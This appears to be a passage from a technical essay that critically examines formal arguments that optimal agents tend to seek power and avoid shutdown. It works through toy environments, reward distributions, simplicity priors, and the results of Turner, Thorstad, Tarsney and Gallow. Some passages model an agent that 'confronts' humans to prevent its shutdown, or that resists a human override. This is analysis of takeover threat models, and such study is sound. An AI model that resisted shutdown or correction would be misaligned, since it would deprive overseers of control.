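| Distribution of rewards | Right | Left | Shutdown | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 47.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 0 |
| Independent, normal | 46.5% | 30.3% | 23.2% | 0 |
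| Independent, exponential | 44.8% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Independent, extremely spread out | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Two rewarded states | 35.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 10.7% |
| One rewarded state | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first four rows follow from the same argument as before, with a different probability of alternating in the left room. That probability is about 10.3% for normal rewards and 12.8% for exponential rewards, compared with 9.4% for uniform rewards.

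Turner gives similar examples. In one small environment, two moves are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are independent and uniform. If high rewards are more common than low ones (the probability of a reward below x is x² instead of x), one move becomes more likely to be optimal, with a probability of 53.75% at γ = 0.5. This proves that the graph alone does not always determine which action is more likely to be optimal, even when rewards are independent and identically distributed. In another environment, one of three courses of action has a 10/24 probability of being optimal if each reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, that probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

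### Uniform or sparse

The usual argument for uniform rewards is that they assume the least. Among distributions on the range from 0 to 1, the uniform one has the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. But which distribution has the highest entropy depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows only the mean and variance of the rewards, the normal distribution does. If the observer knows only that rewards are positive and what their mean is, the exponential distribution does. The table suggests that this choice matters little in the eight-state environment, where all three distributions give right a probability between 45% and 47%.

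The assumption of independent rewards matters far more in large environments, as we saw with the chatbot that fills its whole context window.

Sparse rewards, where only one or a few states count, look more like the tasks people specify, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. If a single rewarded state is chosen uniformly and the routes lead to separate parts of the environment, the probability that a route is uniquely optimal is the fraction of states that lie only on that route. Oddly, this means that adding one corridor state in front of the left room makes left uniquely optimal in 4 cases of 9 and right in 3. With independent uniform rewards, the extra state makes no difference to an agent with γ close to 1. Choosing the rewarded state uniformly is not very realistic either, since people don't build agents just to pass through a particular corridor.

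Some models include an implicit distribution over goals. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the agent receives a reward r for every step it operates and nothing once humans have shut it down. It can "confront" them at some cost, which always succeeds and permanently prevents shutdown. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50r and confronting 99r minus the cost, so the agent confronts if the cost is below about 49r. Every goal in this model gives more reward for running than for being off. If the agent instead receives a reward s for each step it is off, cooperating is worth about 50.25r + 49.75s. If r and s are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and the cost is zero, confronting is better for 49% of goals. The paper's general conclusion about misaligned agents thus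 depends heavily on leaving out goals that reward being off.

*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a forum post, explores whether an observer could avoid choosing a distribution by spreading belief over all possible distributions. It objects that counting permutations is far from what people mean by "most", and proposes that "for most distributions" should mean with high probability under some broad, uninformative prior over distributions of rewards. The space of such distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no uniform measure, so the post tries two substitutes. Both lead back to the ordinary uniform distribution over rewards. The first puts all its weight on distributions that each assign probability 1 to a single reward function, and that function is itself uniformly distributed. The second, a Dirichlet process, has to be centred on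 a distribution chosen beforehand, and its average is that same distribution.

An observer who wants a probability of optimal action doesn't need this second level, because any prior over distributions reduces to one distribution over goals. For example, someone who gives equal credence to independent uniform rewards and to a single rewarded state can take the mean of the two rows in the table. For γ near 1, this gives 42.3% for right, 33.4% for left, 18.0% for shutdown and 6.3% for a tie. The second level can still show how much the observer's candidate distributions differ, which here is 12.5% against 23.5% for shutdown.

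### Weighting goals by simplicity

A third option is to give simple goals more weight. The standard method uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something on a chosen universal computer. A reward function R whose shortest program has K(R) bits gets a weight of 2^−K(R), so each extra bit halves the weight. Such a distribution may be realistic, partly because an agent that stores its goal explicitly has to fit it into limited memory.

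One might hope that simple goals are mostly harmless and that only contrived ones favour seeking power. Turner has argued against this. Take any goal that makes going left optimal, and exchange the rewards of the left room's states with those of their counterparts on the right. The new goal makes going right optimal. A program for it needs only the program for the old goal plus instructions for the exchange. If those instructions take c bits, the new goal has at least 2^−c times the weight of the old one. Different goals stay different after the exchange, so the inequality holds for the totals as well:

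P(goals that favour seeking power) ≥ 2^−c × P(goals that do not)

Turner concluded that simplicity priors give power-seeking goals a non-negligible probability, but the guaranteed minimum depends on c. With c = 10, power-seeking goals get at least about a thousandth of the weight of the others. With c = 100, the guaranteed ratio is about 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible in practice.

Turner first took c to be the same for all environments, reasoning that one short program could search any of them for a suitable exchange of states. A critic pointed out that the program also needs a description of the environment, which counts towards c. The critic thought c would be well over 100 bits even for very simple environments. Turner withdrew the claim that c is universal and accepted that the guarantee gets weaker as environments get more complex.

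He also argued that the true share is probably far above the guaranteed minimum, because many exchanges turn a goal that doesn't favour power into one that does, and because many power-seeking goals have short programs. That is plausible, and it is obvious in the eight-state environment, where "reward the right lower state" is as short as "reward the left lower state". But "reward shutdown" is just as short. The argument shows that weighting by simplicity cannot rule out power-seeking goals, but not that they are more probable than the rest.

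The choice of universal computer also matters, since it is in effect a choice of programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines this choice for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights possible environments by simplicity. Changing the computer changes the bounds on Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant, but nobody knows of a comparable guarantee for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter describe cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice makes the agent misbehave drastically. The paper is about an agent's beliefs about its world, but the same difficulty arises for an observer's beliefs about an agent, because a constant number of bits in program length becomes a constant factor in probability, and twenty bits make that factor about a million.

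For example, consider the eight goals that each reward a single state, and suppose a language has a one-bit code for one of the states and four-bit codes for the other seven. The goal with the short code gets 8/15 of the total weight, and each of the others gets 1/15.

| State with the short code | Right | Left | Shutdown | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 20% | 20% | 53% | 7% |
| Left lower | 20% | 67% | 7% | 7% |
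| Right lower | 67% | 20% | 7% | 7% |

When we predict from data, enough observations eventually outweigh a constant like this. An observer who has not yet seen the agent act has none, and in a small environment the differences between languages are as large as the differences between goals.

Simplicity priors also give considerable weight to goals that leave the agent indifferent. A reward function that gives every state the same reward has one of the shortest programs, and it makes every action optimal. How the observer breaks ties therefore matters much more for a simplicity prior than for a continuous distribution over rewards, where ties have probability zero.

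The choice of programming language matters less when the descriptions of goals differ in length by much more than any reasonable change of language could offset. In the miniature language model with 111,111 finished texts, assigning each text a reward of 0 or 1 by an independent coin flip almost always produces a function that takes about 111,000 bits to write down, while "reward texts that stop at once" takes perhaps a few hundred. Such patternless functions make up nearly all of the coin-flip distribution, but a simplicity prior based on any ordinary programming language gives almost no weight to any one of them. Their combined weight is also small, because 2^111,111 functions with weights near 2^−111,111 add up to at most a modest constant, which the overhead of writing down a table of rewards reduces further. In a large environment, an observer who expects simple goals and one who assumes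 independent rewards are therefore making predictions about almost entirely different agents.

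## What can be said when the distribution is unknown

An observer who can't defend any single distribution over goals can look for conclusions that hold for many distributions. For example, in the eight-state environment, a farsighted agent shuts down with a probability between 20% and 25% under every distribution that treats the states alike and rules out ties. The theorems assume even less, but they only give counts of goals, and turning a count into a probability requires a further assumption.

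### Orbits and "most"

Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, each inner state of the left room at 2, each inner state of the right room at 1, and the start and the two entrances at 0. This agent shuts down. The orbit of its reward function consists of every reward function that assigns the same eight numbers to the eight states in some order. There are 40,320 orders, but swapping equal rewards changes nothing, so the orbit contains 1,680 different reward functions. For agents that maximise average reward, these functions divide as follows.

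| Optimal moves | Reward functions |
|---|---|
| Right only | 681 |
| Left only | 417 |
| Shutdown only | 321 |
| Right and left | 112 |
| Right and shutdown | 78 |
| Left and shutdown | 51 |
| All three | 20 |

Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters. A member votes for right over left if going right is optimal for it and going left is not. Right gets 681 + 78 = 759 votes and left gets 417 + 51 = 468. The other 453 members abstain because both moves are optimal for them or neither is. In a vote between shutting down and doing anything else, 321 members vote for shutdown, 1,210 vote against it, and 149 abstain.

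A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made up of all its relabelled versions. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the optimality probabilities of right and left. The claim that f₁ ≥ f₂ for most distributions then has an exact meaning:

In every orbit, the number of members with f₁ > f₂ is at least the number with f₁ < f₂.

Being certain of one reward function is a special case of a distribution, so the definition covers individual goals as well.

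The definition is demanding because it covers every orbit. If right beats left in this sense, no goal has an orbit with more votes for left than for right. But the definition allows ties, such as the one between right and left among the eight goals that each reward a single state.

Thorstad describes these claims as being about most involutions of an agent's values. An involution is a permutation that only swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest in place. But the vote counts all 40,320 permutations of eight states, and only 764 of them are involutions. Involutions matter in the proofs, where a single one is enough to determine the result of the vote.

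### Why left never outvotes right

The result about left and right is proposition 6.9 of the paper. Its proof exchanges the two rooms by swapping left entrance with right entrance, left upper with right upper, and left lower with right lower. The start and shutdown keep their rewards.

Suppose going left is optimal for some goal and going right is not. After the exchange, the agent can earn just as much in the right room by following the mirror image of its best course in the left room. Anything it does in the left room now earns what the mirror image used to earn in the right room, which was less. Shutting down is worth the same as before. So going right is now optimal and going left is not.

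Exchanging the rooms a second time restores the original goal, so two different goals can't turn into the same one. Each vote for left therefore has its own matching vote for right, and left can't get more votes than right. The argument works at every discount rate. It also works for distributions over goals, with optimality probabilities in place of a verdict for each goal.

Some goals that make the agent go right have mirror images that don't make it go left. Suppose the right upper state has reward 1, shutdown has 0.9 and every other state has 0. At γ = 0.99, staying in the right upper state is worth about 98 and shutting down about 89, so the agent goes right. After the exchange, the reward of 1 is in the left upper state, where the agent can't stay. Going left is then worth only about 49, so the agent shuts down.

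The proposition has two conditions. First, the courses available after the favoured action must include a relabelled copy of all the courses available after the other action. Because the copy must be exact, the proposition doesn't cover shutdown in this environment. Second, no third action can lead to any state that either of the two actions leads to.

A small example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose one door leads to state x, another leads to state y, and the agent stays forever in whichever it enters. The two options are copies of each other. Now add a third door to a corridor z, from which the agent must go on to y. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the door to x is optimal whenever x has a higher reward than y, which has probability 1/2. The door straight to y is optimal only if y has a higher reward than both x and z, which has probability 1/3. The door to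 the corridor is optimal with the remaining probability, 1/6. Adding the third door lowers the probability for the door straight to y but not for the door to x, and exchanging x and y no longer leaves the third option unchanged.

### Agents that maximise average reward

Exact copies of whole courses are rare, so Turner and colleagues prove a second result, theorem 6.13, about long-run behaviour only. It compares two sets of long-run state distributions, D and D′, for an agent that maximises average reward. If D contains a relabelled copy of D′, and the undominated long-run distributions outside both sets share no states with those inside, then for most reward functions the optimum is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′. If D also contains an undominated long-run distribution outside the copy, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

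The theorem is about where the agent ends up, which doesn't always determine its next move. It does when the agent has a choice between two actions that lead to separate regions, and one region's long-run distributions include a copy of the other's.

Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, applies to any state x that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in, provided there is at least one other such state y. If staying in x is strictly optimal, x has a higher reward than y. Swapping the two rewards gives y the higher reward, so x is no longer optimal. Each reward function that makes ending up in x strictly optimal is thus matched by one that makes ending up somewhere else optimal. If there is a third such state, the reverse matching fails, because there are too few reward functions that make ending up in x optimal. In the eight-state environment, x is shutdown, and y can be the left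 lower state or either inner state of the right room.

Copies are harder to find when outcomes are random. Suppose one door leads to two end states with probability 0.5 each. Behind another door, the agent can choose among a hundred lotteries, each leading to one of two further end states with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The best of the hundred will usually be better than a single lottery with nearly the same probabilities, but theorem 6.13 does not apply, because relabelling the states cannot turn 0.5 into 0.51. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of this kind as a topic for future work.

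### When a count becomes a probability

The theorems directly give an inequality between probabilities when the distribution is permutation-invariant, meaning that relabelling the states leaves it unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, as we saw with independent uniform rewards, so a result that holds for most of the orbit must hold for that distribution. Going right is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

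For other distributions, the observer knows only that at least half the members of each orbit satisfy the inequality, counting ties as satisfying it. To get a probability from this, the observer has to decide how likely each member is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" and their comparison with voting give all members equal weight.

Giving the members equal weight amounts to choosing a permutation-invariant distribution, which is one that relabelling leaves unchanged. An observer who considers all 1,680 reward functions in Thorstad's orbit equally likely should put the probability that shutdown is the only optimal move at 321/1,680, or 19%. Suppose instead that designers are trying to build the agent Thorstad describes, and the observer thinks they have a 90% chance of succeeding and will otherwise produce a random member of the orbit. The probability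 then rises to about 92%. The count is still 1,210 to 321 against shutdown, but the observer no longer has a reason to weight the members equally.

### How large the majority is

A single permutation that turns every goal favouring option A into one favouring option B guarantees only that at least as many goals favour B as favour A. Several such permutations can guarantee a large majority for B. If there are n of them, and no two ever produce the same goal, then each goal that favours A is matched by n different goals that favour B. At least n times as many goals therefore favour B, which gives B a share of at least n/(n + 1) among the goals that favour one or the other. Turner and Tadepalli later built such a multiplier into their definition of "most".

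In the eight-state environment, three matching permutations swap shutdown with the left lower, right upper and right lower states respectively. They never produce the same goal, because each puts the highest reward among these four states in a different place. An agent that maximises average reward therefore avoids shutdown for at least three quarters of the goals that are not indifferent. In Thorstad's orbit the majority is 1,210 to 321, or nearly 3.8 to 1. If there were a thousand other states where the agent could stay, the share would be at least 1,000/1,001.

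Similarly, if an agent can settle in any of ten identical rooms, settling outside the first room is better under at least nine tenths of the goals for which that choice makes a difference.

Turner and colleagues ask whether a million suitable involutions would guarantee stronger incentives than one. The number alone isn't enough, because different involutions can produce the same goals. For an agent that maximises average reward, two exchanges of the rooms' inner states prove that right does at least as well as left. One matches upper with upper and lower with lower, and the other matches each room's upper state with the other room's lower state. Yet among the goals that reward a single state, two favour left and two favour right, because both exchanges turn the two that favour left into the same two that favour right. If no two of the million involutions ever produced the same goal, they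 would guarantee a majority of a million to one.

The matching also gives bounds in the other direction. Consider any permutation-invariant distribution without ties, and let γ approach 1. Only five states then matter: shutdown and the two inner states of each room. The agent shuts down if shutdown has the highest reward of the five, which has probability 1/5. It can shut down only if shutdown has a higher reward than the three other states in which it could stay, which has probability 1/4. The probability of shutdown is therefore at least 1/5 and at most 1/4. The same reasoning gives bounds for the other moves.

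| Move | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 50% |
| Left | 25% | 40% |
| Shutdown | 20% | 25% |

These limits hold even when rewards are correlated, and no narrower limits would hold. Rewards spread over many orders of magnitude give 40%, 40% and 20%, as before. Probabilities close to 50%, 25% and 25% arise when every reward is near some maximum but falls short of it by an amount that varies over many orders of magnitude. Alternating in the left room is then rarely worthwhile, because it means accepting half of the lower state's shortfall.

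An observer who doubts that the states are interchangeable can assume only that no goal is more than k times as probable as any other in its orbit, with a larger k for greater doubt. Each goal that favours shutdown still has three partners that favour avoiding shutdown, and each partner is at least 1/k times as probable as that goal. The probability of shutdown is then at most k/(k + 3), leaving ties aside. That is 25% for k = 1, 40% for k = 2 and 77% for k = 10. The bound for simplicity priors has the same form, with one partner for each goal and k = 2^c. Having many partners lowers the bound substantially when k is modest, but even a million partners barely lower it when k is 2^100.

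### Pairs of options do not make a ranking

Most goals may rank right above left, and most may rank left above shutdown, without most goals ranking the three in that order. The members of an orbit that support one comparison need not be the ones that support the other, as Turner and colleagues warn in the case of POWER.

Even if each of two comparisons holds for most goals, both may hold together for only a minority. For example, when rewards are independent and uniform, a farsighted agent's best course on the right is worth more than its best course on the left for 29/48 of goals (60%), and its best course on the left is worth more than shutdown for 7/12 (58%). Both are true for only 139/480 (29%). An observer who needs the probability of the whole order therefore has to compute it separately.

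### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney asks what can be concluded from symmetry when an agent chooses between two positions, each of which leaves it with further choices. The agent maximises expected utility and may assign any utilities to outcomes. On this approach, a position's power depends on the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there.

His "random agent" draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution has the symmetry between outcomes described earlier, it gives positive probability to every region of possible utility functions that has positive volume, and it makes the agent almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. If two options have equal expected utility, the agent picks one at random.

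Tarsney then considers four ways position A can offer more power than position B. For each, he proves what follows about the agent's choice under every distribution that meets the conditions.

| Position A has more power because | Guaranteed probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Above 1/2 |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so A allows some improvement in every direction | 1 |
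| It offers a relabelled copy of every lottery that B offers, and others too | At least 1/2 |
| A relabelled copy of B's set lies strictly inside A's set | Above 1/2 |

To illustrate the first kind of power, suppose B leads to outcome 1 and A gives a choice between outcomes 1 and 2. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, half of all random agents prefer outcome 2 and choose A. The rest can get outcome 1 either way and choose between A and B at random, so the probability of choosing A is 3/4.

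For the second, let B be an even lottery over three outcomes, and let A allow the agent to raise any one outcome's probability to 0.4, which lowers the other two to 0.3. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes strictly prefers A and will accept some risk to get it. Suppose that trying for A brings about the worst outcome with probability p. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and the others 0 compares 0.4 × (1 − p) with 1/3, and tries for A if p is below about 17%. An agent that gives two outcomes utility 1 and the third 0 compares 0.7 × (1 − p) with 2/3, and tries only if p is below about 5%.

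An example of Tarsney's shows that relabelling weakens the guarantee. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we exchange outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and a second lottery as well. Yet the agent is no more likely to go down. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2.

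This example is also a counterexample to the strict version of theorem 6.13. If the three outcomes are states in which the agent stays forever, the extra lottery is uniquely best for every goal that ranks outcome 2 above outcome 1, which meets the strict version's condition. But exchanging the rewards of outcomes 1 and 2 turns every vote for up into a vote for down and vice versa, so the vote is tied in every orbit. The proof fails because an extra option can be best for some goals without adding any votes, since those goals would have favoured going down anyway. The weaker claim, that down does at least as well as up, still holds, and in the eight-state environment the extra option does add votes.

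Tarsney argues that acquiring free information gives an agent at least as much power in the sense of inclusion. The agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have otherwise, so it keeps every lottery it had. He admits that real choices seldom fit this pattern neatly, since most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. He also sets aside preferences about the agent's own actions. If an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power as such, no choice can have a guaranteed probability of 1, though Tarsney sees no reason, under ignorance, to consider such an aversion more likely than an attraction.

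### Where symmetry gives no answer

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions that we can work out for ten outcomes.

In the first position, the agent removes one outcome of its choice, and each of the other nine has probability 1/9. In the second, it picks one outcome to have probability 3/12, and each of the other nine has probability 1/12.

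| Agent | Value of removing an outcome | Value of favouring an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easily pleased agent chooses to remove its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses to favour its one good outcome. Both kinds of agent are compatible with symmetry, because the observer can have no idea which outcome is the special one. Neither distribution satisfies Tarsney's condition that no region has probability zero, but distributions that satisfy it can be as close to either one as we like. Symmetry therefore allows the probability of choosing the first position to be almost 0, almost 1 or anything in between.

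Tarsney considers measuring power by taking the highest probability the agent could give to an outcome in a set, then averaging over all sets of outcomes. For ten outcomes, the average is about 0.56 for removing and 0.58 for favouring. Favouring is therefore the more powerful position by this measure, but the easily pleased agent chooses removing.

If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 11% of agents choose to remove an outcome and 89% choose to favour one. When utilities are rescaled so that an agent's worst outcome is at 0 and its best is at 1, the agent prefers to remove an outcome exactly when the other eight utilities add up to more than 5. The sum of eight independent uniform draws exceeds 5 with probability 4,541/40,320. To predict an agent's choice, an observer needs to know whether it rates middling outcomes nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the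 worst, but not which outcomes it prefers.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so no other position is better for any goal. Expected utilities change continuously with probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Even this depends on what the agent already has. Suppose it can either remove one of the ten outcomes or gamble on gaining absolute power, and it gets its worst outcome if the gamble fails. The hard-to-please agent gambles if its chance of success is above 1/9. The easily pleased agent never gambles, because removing its bad outcome already gives it everything it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence may predict relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are far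 from absolute power and seeking power is risky.

### Gallow's biases

Gallow assumes more about the distribution than symmetry. He assumes that how well an agent's desires are satisfied in some possible worlds carries no information about how well they are satisfied in others. He finds that an agent with desires randomly selected in this way is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list.

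The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value is an average of utilities. Suppose an agent can choose either of two outcomes for certain, or a coin flip between two others, and its utilities for the four outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed. The coin flip is the best option with probability 7/24, or 29%, and each certain outcome is best with probability 35%. Gallow's threshold for three options is one third, which each certain outcome exceeds by about two percentage points.

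Later choices have an opposing effect when they also involve chance. In a forum discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow explained that an early action with more choices after it is the first step of more plans but is also less predictable, and said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. The following figures, again for independent uniform utilities, show that either effect can be stronger. The agent has three early actions. Two lead to outcomes that are certain, and the third leads to a choice between two further options.

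| What each of the two later options is | Probability that the third action is best |
|---|---|
| A certain outcome | 50% |
| A coin flip between two outcomes | 41% |
| An even lottery over a very large number of outcomes | 25% |

Keeping options open is favoured in the first two cases and disfavoured in the third, where both later options are worth almost exactly 1/2.

Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably bring about an existential catastrophe. One reason is that the biases are small. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And a bias towards having options is not the same as a bias towards making those options as secure as possible.

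The biases also depend on the assumption of independence. In the earlier choice between two certain outcomes and a coin flip, suppose that the agent values exactly one of the four outcomes, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The coin flip is then best with probability 1/2, and each certain outcome with probability 1/4. The distribution is as symmetric as before, but the bias is now in favour of chance instead of against it. In the same discussion, Gallow said that his distribution over desires was the natural place to object, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead.

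*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid that question. It argues that the possibility of a human override disadvantages an agent whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the agent's persistence instead of from a distribution over goals. It concedes that the size of the effect remains open. But like the model of confrontation discussed earlier, it has to exclude goals that reward being off, because an agent that values only being switched off loses nothing when humans switch it off.

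## From an optimal policy to the states the agent visits

An observer who knows how likely each course of action is to be optimal still has to work out where the agent will go. For an agent that always follows an optimal policy, the probability of visiting a state s is a sum over the courses c open to it:

P(agent visits s) = Σ P(agent follows c) × P(c leads to s)

When several courses are optimal, the first factor depends on how the agent picks one. The second depends on chance and on whether "leads to s" means that the agent passes through s or ends up there.

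Chance can greatly change how often an agent ends up in a state, even when it doesn't change the agent's choice. Suppose that in the eight-state environment, an agent entering either room has a 10% chance of breaking down at the entrance and shutting down for good. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ is close to 1. The risk doesn't change which move is best, because an agent that prefers a room to shutdown also prefers a 90% chance of the room to certain shutdown. Shutting down is still optimal for 23.5% of goals. For the other 76.5%, the agent tries to enter a room and has a 10% chance of breaking down, so its overall probability of ending up shut down is about 31%.

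### Ties

When exactly one of the eight states, chosen at random, carries a reward, the probabilities that right, left and shutdown are optimal are 4/8, 4/8 and 2/8. They add up to 10/8 because all three moves are optimal when the reward is at the start. If the agent is equally likely to choose each move when moves tie, the predicted probabilities are 5/12 for right, 5/12 for left and 1/6 for shutdown.

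Splitting ties equally is an assumption about the agent. An indifferent agent might instead choose at random among the eleven courses, and would then go right with probability 6/11 and shut down with probability 1/11. A program that takes the first of several equally good actions on its list will always make whichever move the programmer happened to list first. Without knowing the rule, an observer can give only a range:

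P(a is the only optimal action) ≤ P(agent takes a) ≤ P(a is optimal)

For shutdown in the one-reward case, the range is from 1/8 to 2/8, but it can be much wider in other cases. If an independent coin flip gives each state a reward of 0 or 1 and the agent maximises average reward, two or more moves tie under 21 out of every 32 goals.

| Move | Only optimal move | Optimal, perhaps with others | Ties split equally |
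|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19% | 78% | 45% |
| Left | 9% | 56% | 29% |
| Shutdown | 6% | 53% | 26% |

The figures in the last column are close to those for uniform rewards, but they depend on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that always breaks ties in favor of shutting down would shut down for more than half of these goals.

With a continuous distribution over reward functions, ties between different visit distributions have probability zero. Two visit distributions f and f′ have the same value only if

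Σ (f(s) − f′(s)) × R(s) = 0

The reward functions that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume in the space of all reward functions. There are finitely many pairs of visit distributions to compare, so the surfaces together have no volume either.

Two actions can still tie under every goal if they have the same effect, like two buttons that open the same door. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of the paper with Smith and colleagues, treats such actions as one. An observer who only wants to know which states the agent visits can also treat them as one.

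Ties are also common when the agent maximises average reward, even if the rewards are continuous. An agent that can get from any state to any other can spend its first million steps anywhere without lowering its long-run average. Every first move is then optimal for every goal, so knowing that the agent maximises average reward doesn't help the observer predict which one it will make. In the eight-state environment, the first move is predictable only because the agent can't undo it.

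Coarse rewards, sparse rewards and simplicity priors also produce ties. In these cases, the observer should report the probability of a tie separately before applying any tie-breaking rule.

### Passing through a state and ending there

With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the five undominated courses in the eight-state environment give two different forecasts for most states.

| State | Probability that the agent ever visits it | Expected share of its time in the long run |
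|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0 |
| Shutdown | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Left entrance | 29.4% | 0 |
| Left upper | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Left lower | 29.4% | 24.7% |
| Right entrance | 47.1% | 0 |
| Right upper | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Right lower | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The theorems about average reward concern only long-run behaviour, so they give no reason to expect the agent to avoid a state. An agent can also keep returning to a state without staying there. The agent settles permanently in the left lower state with probability 20%, but keeps returning to it with probability 29.4%, because some goals make it alternate between the two inner states. By Corollary 6.14, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up staying in any given state, but the alternating agents count as having ended up elsewhere.

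An agent can be certain to visit a state even if it is very unlikely to end up there. Suppose the only way forward is through a hall with doors to six rooms, and the agent can stay forever in the hall or in any of the rooms. Under the same assumptions, it enters the hall with probability 1 but ends up there with probability 1/7. If the agent could damage something in the hall on its way through, the probability of entering is the relevant one.

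The shutdown result can help predict whether an agent will enter shutdown, but only if shutdown is permanent. Suppose operators want to switch an agent off, upgrade it and switch it on again. After the upgrade it can settle in any of three states, while refusing leads to a fourth. A farsighted agent with independent uniform rewards lets them switch it off for three quarters of goals, and it never stays off permanently. A forecast that agents avoid shutdown would be wrong most of the time here, but this doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

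The entries of the visit distribution are discounted numbers of visits, not probabilities. If the environment involves no chance, the observer need only check whether a state's entry is above zero to know whether the agent visits it. If it does involve chance, the usual way to find the probability of a visit is to compute the agent's policy, then remove every exit from the state and work out how often that policy gets stuck there. The policy has to come first because an agent that knew it couldn't leave might choose a different route.

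### POWER measures something else

It is tempting to skip these calculations and predict that the agent will go wherever it would have the most power. Turner's measure of power takes the highest value V*(s, γ) that the agent can attain from state s, subtracts the reward of s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and averages the result over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

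The factor in front rescales the total to an amount per step. If rewards are independent and uniform, a state that leaves the agent no choices has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which a farsighted agent can choose among n places to stay has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the expected maximum of n uniform draws.

In the first version of the paper, Turner wrote that how likely an action is to be optimal is roughly proportional to the power it supplies, and concluded that optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources. Two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that the main theorem did not support this. Turner accepted the correction in a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which explains the problem with an example that Shah suggested.

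In the example, a person can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Someone who has finished trade school can still go to college. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers available and has a POWER of 3/4 in the farsighted limit, compared with 2/3 for college. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal for two thirds of goals.

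POWER averages optimal value over goals, whereas optimality probability is the share of goals for which a choice is optimal. For the two thirds of goals whose best career requires college, both schools lead to the same career, and trade school only delays it. The delay barely matters to a farsighted agent, so these goals add almost nothing to the difference in POWER. For the other third, the best career is open only through trade school, and an agent that goes to college gets the second best. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4 and the second best 1/2, so college is worth 1/4 less on average for these goals. One third of 1/4 is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Trade school therefore has more POWER, even though college is slightly better for most goals.

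The theorem that Shah and Kosoy questioned is about a different quantity, the contribution of a course to the POWER of the starting state. A course's contribution is the probability that it is optimal times its average value per step when it is optimal. In the college example, the courses that go straight to college contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and those through trade school contribute 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, even though trade school as a state has a POWER of 3/4. With uniform rewards, the average value per step lies between 1/2 and 1, so a course that contributes 100 times as much as another must be at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. The inequality is correct, but Turner described the relationship as "a bit tautological", and nobody can compute the contributions without first working out which goals make each course optimal.

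The eight-state environment gives another reason not to infer probabilities from POWER. The next table compares the three states the agent can enter first, again with independent uniform rewards.

| First state entered | POWER, γ near 1 | Probability, γ near 1 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | Probability, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right entrance | 0.67 | 47.1% | 0.67 | 37.0% |
| Left entrance | 0.58 | 29.4% | 0.61 | 30.6% |
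| Shutdown | 0.50 | 23.5% | 0.50 | 32.4% |

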